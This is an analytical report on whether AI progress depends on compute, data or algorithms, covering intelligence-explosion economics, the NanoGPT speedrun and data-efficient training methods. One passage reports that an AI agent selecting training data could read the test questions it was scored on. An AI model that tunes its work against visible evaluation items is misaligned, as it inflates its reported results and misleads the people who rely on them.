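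Training budgets at the frontier have grown about fivefold a year, so developing an innovation takes a shrinking share of a leading company's budget. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. If the most valuable innovations are in the half that took the most compute to develop, a limit on compute would slow progress more than the count implies.

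Good ideas can also be hard to recognise without much compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divided advances into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute. In their small test models, the first group improved performance, while the second had no effect or made it slightly worse. A researcher with few chips could easily have discarded the second group. All the compute-dependent advances they examined changed the attention mechanism, a pattern that might help researchers guess which ideas to test at a larger scale.

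Small tests also commonly lead researchers to overrate an idea. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described ideas that work in small models and then fail in large ones. Some ideas do carry over. A speedrun contestant invented the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, for the contest's tiny training runs, and large developers later adopted it.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

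Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can make up for a shortage of research compute. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the available compute caps what any number of researchers can achieve.

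The table shows what their formula implies if a company adds researchers but keeps compute fixed, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the research effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other. Using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, they estimated a σ of 2.58.

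They then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models keep growing, so each experiment gets more expensive even as chips get cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

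Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes its meaning. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, but the second estimate depends on measuring that number.

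The assumed ratio also looks wrong for at least one company. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

### A software intelligence explosion

The question matters most if AI takes over AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A software intelligence explosion is a version of this with fixed hardware. AI systems improve the algorithms, the improved algorithms make the systems more capable or let more copies run on the same chips, and progress speeds up. If this worked, it would be a powerful argument for the strong claim, though the systems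 might still need new data.

Whitfill and Wu work out when an AI that can completely replace a human researcher could lead to an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the growing AI workforce outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, adding more AI researchers soon stops helping. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have started one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

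A shortage of compute for experiments could limit efficiency gains. So could a fixed training budget, if new algorithms save much less compute in small training runs than in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing unless T also rises.

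A good reply from the same paper is that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because growing budgets made those methods the most useful. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed scale. The speedrun results support this a little, since contestants kept finding improvements on fixed hardware. Many models of an intelligence explosion don't address this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, explicitly excludes both kinds of compute shortage.

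Ho thinks the evidence on scale makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, even though his higher estimate of yearly progress makes it more likely. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated research could improve software by five orders of magnitude in a year.

### A rough test of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. This requires three numbers to multiply to more than 1:

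return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The first number is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. The paper assumes that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The third is 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, so one more point on the index takes about a sixth more effective compute. The second number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

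When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, this is a productivity gain of 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. According to the paper, the survey figure is too high, so the true gain is probably further below the threshold. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will keep rising as models improve.

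The result depends on uncertain estimates. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the first number rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The same survey would then suggest that the loop is already self-sustaining. Other corrections weaken that conclusion. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. The figure of 6.5 also depends on treating better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, and Gundlach's experiments give good reason to doubt that they are.

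Even a loop that passes the test could stop after a short burst. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, the total would only fall by half.

### What AI agents have achieved in the speedrun

The NanoGPT contest also shows how well AI can do this kind of research by itself. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that AI agents had received credit for four recent records by April (METR 2026). In July, METR published a more careful comparison of what people and agents achieve for the same money.

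METR first estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two leading contestants and having an AI model judge how much work each record had taken. A 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and this hardly changed as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may not be true of larger models, since contestants could test an idea in a couple of minutes, while confirming a new pre-training method at the frontier can cost millions of dollars.

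METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. It measured each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a human would achieve the same improvement. The model would achieve more than a human on a smaller budget.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a person could find a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the two models' gains. He or she described most of their changes as adjusting settings, which would be less useful for improving other models.

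These gains are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of human work that METR estimates went into the contest, though people working with AI might do much better than agents alone. The agents also relied heavily on compute. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of their runs, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. The human contestants mostly tested their ideas on a single chip.

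## How much of the measured progress came from better data

Speedrun contestants all train on the same text, but commercial developers keep changing theirs. The usual estimates count any resulting improvement as algorithmic progress. If a developer replaces a trillion tokens of random web pages with a trillion tokens of clear explanations, the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the amount of compute all stay the same, so a higher score looks like it came from a better algorithm.

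The measured contribution of better data depends on how researchers measure performance. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues used loss, which training on a dataset full of worked exam questions probably wouldn't reduce much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that better data mainly improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness. If so, the later, higher estimates, which use benchmarks, include more progress from better data than the 2024 estimate does. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says he and his co-authors once tried to split the progress between better use of parameters and better use of data. They attributed most of it to better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

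### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of what forecasters now call algorithmic progress comes from data, and that they should track data separately. He can name only a few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect. The main one is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which also depends on good problems to train on.

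Millidge's best-known example is Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. He says its design and training procedure are practically identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs vastly better. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Developers used to train models on almost uncurated web pages. They now use text that closely resembles the tests, much of it written by models or paid experts. Similarly, a child drilled for an exam since birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 probably still retains more about material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

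Qwen3 is a weak example of progress from better data, because its developers also used much more text, which takes more compute for a model of a given size. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner example. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model of standard design on 280 billion carefully selected tokens. It beat the Llama 2 model of the same size by 5 percentage points on the MMLU exam questions, with a seventh of the compute.

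Millidge admits he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. As a direct test, he proposes training an old and a new design on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute each time.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of that experiment on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes start with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

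Patel and Han trained combinations of these with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and searched for the best model size each time. Every model split text into tokens the same way and read passages of the same length. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because loss wouldn't have been a fair measure for models that had learned from different text.

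Each saving is the compute an older combination used divided by the least compute a newer one needed to reach the same score. If the older combination used 10^19 FLOP, a saving of 12 times means that the newer one needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Saving per year | Saving over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.51 times | 12.0 times |
| Model recipe only | 1.24 times | 3.7 times |
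| Both | 1.57 times | about 15 times |

Newer text wasn't always better. Training on The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and program code, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of The Pile helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. It might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

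### Why the two savings don't multiply

If the separate savings from better text and better recipes multiplied, the total would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. The measured joint saving is only about 15 times, or about 20 at the top of its error range (1.65 times a year). Patel and Han nonetheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that adding one contribution from the recipe and one from the text explained 88% of the variation in scores.

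Both results can be right, because test points and compute savings are different units. The amount of compute that a point is worth depends on how fast scores rise with compute. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 2 points on the old text but 6 on the new text. Suppose also that, at the budget of interest, the new text adds 6 points and the new recipe adds 1 point on either text. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern:

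| Change | Points gained | Points per tenfold compute | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe, old text | 1 | 2 | 10^(1/2), or 3.2 times |
| Old recipe, new text | 6 | 6 | 10^(6/6), or 10 times |
| New recipe, new text | 7 | 6 | 10^(7/6), or 15 times |

The gains in points add up exactly, but multiplying the separate compute savings gives 32 times instead of 15. With the old text, a developer would need 3.2 times the compute to gain the one point that the new recipe provides. With the new text, scores rise faster as compute increases, so gaining the same point takes only about 1.5 times the compute.

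This may not be the whole explanation. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, so some of the remaining 12% of the variation is noise. If the text causes most of the differences in score, a sum of separate text and recipe effects could fit well overall but miss a sizeable interaction between the two.

Because of the shortfall, data's share of the progress also depends on which improvement comes first. A developer who adopted the new text first would save a factor of 12, and the new recipe would then save only about another factor of 1.25. If the recipe came first, it would save a factor of 3.7 and the text about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the total gain in the first case and 52% in the second. Data contributes more than the recipe either way, but possibly by much less than the headline figures suggest.

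### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment couldn't detect the largest algorithmic gains anyone has measured. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han used the best model size at every budget, so their results couldn't include gains from the switch from LSTMs or the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the gains in their study to those two changes. Leaving them out helps explain why the joint rate of 1.57 times a year is so far below the standard estimate of about 3.

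The models were also tiny. The largest training run used about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and Patel and Han note that some methods help only in large models or with long texts. They think much research on model design was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They also did limited tuning, concentrating on the peak learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments to the parameters get. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

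The roughly 30-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that 3.7 times is too low even for small models. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. The contest isn't quite comparable, because a published recipe also has to work for much larger models, but it still shows that better algorithms can save far more compute when the training text is fixed than the published recipes did.

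Data may also have contributed more than the experiment shows, because Patel and Han didn't test paid expert examples or model-written text. But they used small models, which probably made data's contribution look larger. A small model has little capacity, so removing junk from its training data helps it a lot, while a large model may be able to learn from nearly everything.

### How filtering and mixing save compute

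Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM to compare datasets fairly. It fixes the model and the training procedure for each of several budgets, so that researchers change only the text. The raw material is 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To make their own best dataset, the team worked in stages:

1. They extracted the main text from each page. Doing this well, instead of using the text that Common Crawl supplies, added at least 2.5 points to the average score on a group of 22 tests.
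2. They applied simple rules to remove spam and pages in other languages, then deleted duplicates.
3. They trained a small classifier to tell good documents from ordinary ones, and kept the 10% that it rated highest.

The model's score depended heavily on which texts the classifier was given as examples of good data. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, the resulting model scored 35.7, compared with 41.0 when they used written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People's judgements of quality were not much use for choosing text. "Good" therefore seems to mean text that resembles answers to questions, which is also what models have to produce on the tests. This fits Millidge's comparison with the Flynn effect, though the model hadn't simply memorised the answers, since deleting overlapping MMLU questions from the training text didn't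 lower its MMLU score.

Developers also mix sources, commonly combining two thirds web text with one third drawn from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and a question-and-answer site. Adding these other sources raised the average score from 23.7 to 25.9 for an older web collection, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for the best-filtered web text. Well-filtered web text can apparently be better training data than the traditional high-quality sources, at least as measured by tests of general language ability.

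After training on 2.6 trillion tokens, including some added code and mathematics, the team's largest model scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta, scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, and the last several trillion can't have added much.

A filter's advantage may disappear with enough compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and trained models of different sizes, often with many passes over the text. Filtering helped a model with 15 million parameters, but for models with 330 million or more, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. These larger models even benefited from extra documents whose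 words were in random order, presumably because words that belong together still appeared in the same document.

Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, or 1.7 million times Chinchilla's compute. This is a very large extrapolation from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that filtered text still did better at the largest budget it tested, if developers repeated the text and adjusted the weight decay. The two results are compatible because filtering helps most when there is too little compute to learn from all the data.

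### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation produces some of the largest savings because the "student" model learns more from each position in the text. Ordinary text provides only one correct token per position. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model also gives the student a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the student can learn that "sofa" would have been almost as likely as "chair".

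According to Epoch AI, the student model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A researcher who counts only the student's compute would record an efficiency gain of about 33 times. But someone had to train BERT first, so the two together took about 103% of BERT's training compute.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer wants one student and has to train the teacher too, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient only when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that is higher for larger students. Beyond that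 amount, ordinary training catches up even if the teacher's training compute isn't counted. A very strong teacher can also make a small student worse, because the student can't imitate it well.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason it keeps getting cheaper to use a model of a given quality, but distillation is much less likely to explain new records at the frontier. Ho also doubts that distillation and other data gains account for all the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

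### What this means for the strong claim

Filtering supports the strong claim more than the label "data progress" suggests, because a filter is itself an algorithm and adds no knowledge to the record. In the Patel and Han experiment, the factor of 12 came almost entirely from choosing better text, most of it from web pages that anyone could have collected. OpenWebText already had enough text for the largest runs, which needed only about 6 billion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The gain doesn't necessarily mean that the models became better at learning from the same text.

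Developers can't keep improving their selection from a fixed stock of text indefinitely. The best DataComp-LM dataset keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens available. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion. Mohri and colleagues calculate that repeating the filtered text wouldn't fully make up the difference, so the developer would have to accept worse text or find more.

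Davidson describes another limit, the "human-quality ceiling", in his essay for Forethought. Filtering can raise the average quality of training text only towards that of the best human work. To go further, an AI would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, which is possible but harder. Davidson expects this to slow progress but not stop it. He thinks the effect is probably small if progress hasn't slowed in areas where the data is already close to the ceiling.

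Distillation gives the strong claim less support. It lets a single developer get a much better model without more data or chips of its own, but only if somebody else has already paid to train a stronger one, so the field as a whole can't advance this way.

AI might be able to do much of the remaining data selection itself. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past dataset improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. Such researchers could train small models on different selections of data and keep whatever worked. Datasets might improve much faster once AI takes over AI research.

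In 2026, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tested the effect of data selection alone on a small model that answers questions about images. An AI agent could choose and reorder the training examples but couldn't change the model, the training program or the compute per run. The model averaged 62.8% on ten tests when trained on the agent's best selection, up from 58.8% with the team's own best selection. The team's selection had taken five researchers months of work and over 200,000 hours of chip time, while the agent had a budget of 11,000 hours.

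The agent had the advantage of starting from the team's collection and being able to read the test questions. The team also reported the best of 19 attempts on the same ten tests, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. The agent spent three days altering the training examples to fix an apparent weakness in science questions before it discovered that the grading program was rejecting correct answers because of a line break. Each training run took about 38 hours, so even an agent that made no such mistakes would need a lot of compute to find out which text works.

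## How much more a fixed body of text can teach

Besides choosing better text, developers can try to learn more from the same text. This is closer to what the strong claim requires, because developers eventually run out of good text to choose, but nobody knows how much a much better algorithm could learn from the text they already have.

### The floor under the loss

The Chinchilla formula gives a limit for ordinary training. With the amount of text D fixed, an infinitely large model has no size penalty, which leaves:

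lowest possible loss = E + B/D^β

For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants give:

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss with 70 billion parameters | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with unlimited parameters | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Text an unlimited model needs to match Chinchilla | 320 billion tokens | 190 billion tokens |
| Saving in text | 4.4 times | 7.4 times |

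Patel estimates that an unlimited model would need a tenth of the text, a larger reduction than either of the other estimates. All these reductions are tiny compared with the gap between how much text people and language models need.

But this floor belongs to a training recipe as well as to a text, so a better recipe could lower it.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest change is to read the text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still cites their finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula that Muennighoff's team used. If a model reads U different tokens once and then repeats them R times, the whole run is worth this many fresh tokens:

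U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes through the text would be worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, and 16 passes would be worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes could be worth more than 16 times as much as one.

A model that reads the same text too often overfits, meaning it memorises details of that text and gets worse at predicting other text. This formula allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff's team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

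Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text. They found that each extra pass does more damage than the one before, and the damage is worse for larger models and smaller texts. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty of P × R × N/U to the Chinchilla loss, where P is a fitted constant.

They then tested three formulas by using each to calculate how best to train a model with 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 500 million tokens, and then training that model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

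| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Past a certain point, then, a developer with spare compute should train a larger model instead of repeating the text again.

### Weight decay and ensembles

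In the experiment described earlier, which used 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues began with ordinary training. For a model with 300 million parameters, more passes over the data first lowered the loss and then raised it. Larger models hardly helped, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a minimum loss of about 3.73 for 200 million tokens. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different text and 200 million tokens is well below the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Still, it suggests that ordinary training had brought the loss about as low as it could with that much text.

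The team then increased weight decay, the penalty on large parameter values. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best settings here ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. Loss now fell steadily as models grew, following the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size therefore roughly halved the gap between the loss and 3.43.

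Lovelace and colleagues confirmed the benefit of strong weight decay on a different set of models. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, but it made models worse when they were trained on each token only once. This may be why developers with plenty of text settled on the lower value.

Kim and colleagues improved results further by averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the documents. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. One theory is that a text contains many clues to what comes next, and each model tends to rely on only some of them. In line with this, large ensembles worked best when their members were slightly overfitted, with twice as many passes through the text and half as much weight decay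 as the best single model.

| Recipe | Loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best result | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are fitted limits. The best single model the team trained saved a factor of 2.09, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models saved a factor of 3.75. The team found similar savings with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, so it expects them to continue at larger scales. That prediction extrapolates a long way from only four points, which are themselves extrapolated.

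### Smaller models and a test on mathematics

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but distillation can save most of that compute. Kim and colleagues had an eight-model ensemble write new text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. The distilled model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model.

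More surprisingly, a student can outperform a teacher of its own size. With a single model of that size as the teacher, the student's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best normally trained model of the same size. The student had no source of facts except the same 200 million tokens, so the teacher hadn't learned everything it could from them.

The team's largest saving, 17.5 times, comes from adding mathematical knowledge to Llama 3.2 3B, an existing Meta model. The team used 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion and averaged the scores on three mathematics tests.

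| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
| With smaller batches | 34.5% |
| With repeated passes as well | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

This comparison is too favourable to the ensemble. Smaller batches alone account for 3.9 of the 10 points it gained over the default run, and they might also have improved training on the full collection. The original model had also already been trained on a lot of other text, so the saving applies only to specialist data.

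### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The NanoGPT speedrun rewards fast training. In 2026, a research company called Q Labs started the Slowrun, a contest with the opposite rules. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much compute and time as they like, and the lowest loss wins.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, using a tenth as much text. Contestants reached this result within a few weeks.

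Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised this to 12.9 times. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so their method collects many models from a few long runs:

1. Train a model in cycles of two passes. Each cycle begins with large adjustments, which push the model away from its last solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. Save a copy at the end of every cycle.
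2. After the first eight cycles, train the model to match the previous copy's probabilities as well as the actual next token.
3. At the end, use a small sample of unseen text to decide how much weight each copy should get, then average their predictions.

The method borrows the idea of weighting many explanations from Solomonoff induction, but it weights each copy by how much it helps to predict unseen text, not by simplicity. A copy can be useful without being good by itself. When the team kept only the eight copies with the highest weights, just two were among the eight best individual models.

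Q Labs measures savings against a reference curve made with nanochat, Karpathy's small open project. The curve gives the amount of text the nanochat models would need to reach a given loss. The table applies the same curve to two simpler runs from the paper to show where the savings come from. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

| Method | Total passes | Loss | Saving in text | Compute (FLOP) |
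|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.80 | 2.3 times | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| One model | 4 | 3.37 | 4.0 times | 4.3 × 10^18 |
| Ensemble of eight models | 256 | 3.05 | 10 times | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.00 | 12 times | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| q0, larger version | 960 | 2.99 | 12.9 times | 1.0 × 10^21 |

A single pass already needs 2.3 times less data than the nanochat reference, so that reference is easy to beat when text is this scarce. Compared with one model making four passes, the larger version of q0 reduces the data needed by a factor of only about 3.2. Kim and colleagues achieved a similar factor, 3.75, against a baseline that also repeated its text, so the two projects' results are closer than their headline figures are.

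The gains carry over to other tests. On three sets of fairly easy questions about science and everyday physics, the larger q0 ensemble averaged 66%, about the same as a nanochat model trained on 1.6 billion tokens.

### What the saved text costs in compute

The ensemble of eight models matched an ordinary run on about a billion tokens. If that run had used a model of the same size and read each token once, it would have taken 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. The ensemble would then have used about 26 times as much compute and a tenth of the text. By the same calculation, the larger version of q0 used 75 times as much compute as an ordinary run to reduce the text needed by a factor of 12.9.

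The true compute ratio is higher than this estimate. The nanochat models are smaller, so the ordinary runs used less compute than the estimate assumes. The q0 models also send each token through ten of their 30 layers five times, so a pass takes about 2.3 times as much compute as the usual formula implies. Running the previous copy as a teacher adds as much as another third. Correcting for the repeated layers and the teacher raises the ratio for the larger version from 75 to more than 200.

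Returns also diminish quickly. Going from 256 to 960 passes takes nearly four times the compute and raises the saving from 12 to 12.9.

These experiments are good evidence that compute can replace data, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to do so. The q0 method needs only about 56 passes to match the ensemble's 256. Each of its passes takes more compute, so in total it uses roughly 2.5 times less compute on the same text. But the experiments don't support the part of the strong claim that says developers need no more compute, because these methods reduce the need for text by using far more compute.

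This could still be worthwhile for a company that keeps buying chips. Training compute at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year, so a factor of 26 is about two years' growth. It is harder to know whether extra compute would substitute for data nearly as well with trillions of tokens.

### Whether the savings last in larger models

The widest test so far had discouraging results for repetition. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. They kept the Chinchilla formula but counted each extra token as a fraction of a fresh one. Like Muennighoff's team, they found that this fraction shrinks with more repeats. They found that it also shrinks with larger models and with more fresh text per parameter.

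The fitted constants give an upper limit on how much repeating the text can help. The table shows this limit for models trained on 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Most that unlimited passes can be worth |
|---|---|
| 30 million | about 15 times the original text |
| 600 million | about 5 times |
| 7 billion | about 2.5 times |
| 70 billion | about 1.6 times |

The last two rows go well beyond the sizes that Qin and colleagues tested, and small errors in the exponents would change them a lot. If they are roughly right, repeating Chinchilla's training text without limit could have helped it at most as much as adding 60% more new text.

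This doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, who expect their savings to persist. Qin and colleagues trained no ensembles, and their strongest weight decay was half of what Kim and colleagues used for their largest models. Kim and colleagues also let model size grow without limit for each amount of text, whereas the table keeps model size and text in proportion. But Qin and colleagues' results are a serious reason not to assume that a tenfold saving on 100 million tokens would hold at the frontier, where models are hundreds of times larger and the text is about a million times longer. Nobody has published an ensemble experiment near that scale.

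### Diffusion language models

Another way to get more from each page is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead fills in randomly hidden tokens in a passage, using the visible tokens on both sides. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives an ordinary model about 1,000 prediction problems, the same ones on every pass. The same passage has 2^1000 possible patterns of hidden tokens, so a diffusion model practically never gets the same problem twice.

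In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion models with ordinary language models. Each model had a billion parameters and was trained on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. A diffusion model with only 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with three times as many. The team then trained a larger model of each kind on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one. When unique text was plentiful, ordinary models did better.

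Diffusion models also need more compute to reach their best performance. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports the same pattern and gives a formula for the compute needed for a diffusion model to outperform an autoregressive one.

It is less clear whether diffusion itself causes the benefit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to hiding tokens at random, and finds that ordinary models can match or beat diffusion models when trained with similar random disruption and enough weight decay. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but didn't close the gap with diffusion models.

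The explanation based on disruption and weight decay seems more likely. Kim and colleagues showed that ordinary models perform badly when trained on repeated text at the usual weight decay, so a comparison that keeps the usual settings would make any alternative look good. The practical lesson is similar either way, since both kinds of model learn more from a small text when something stops them from memorising it.

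### Rephrasing the text

Developers can also have a model rewrite each document in a particular form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. They then train a new model on both the originals and the rewritten versions.

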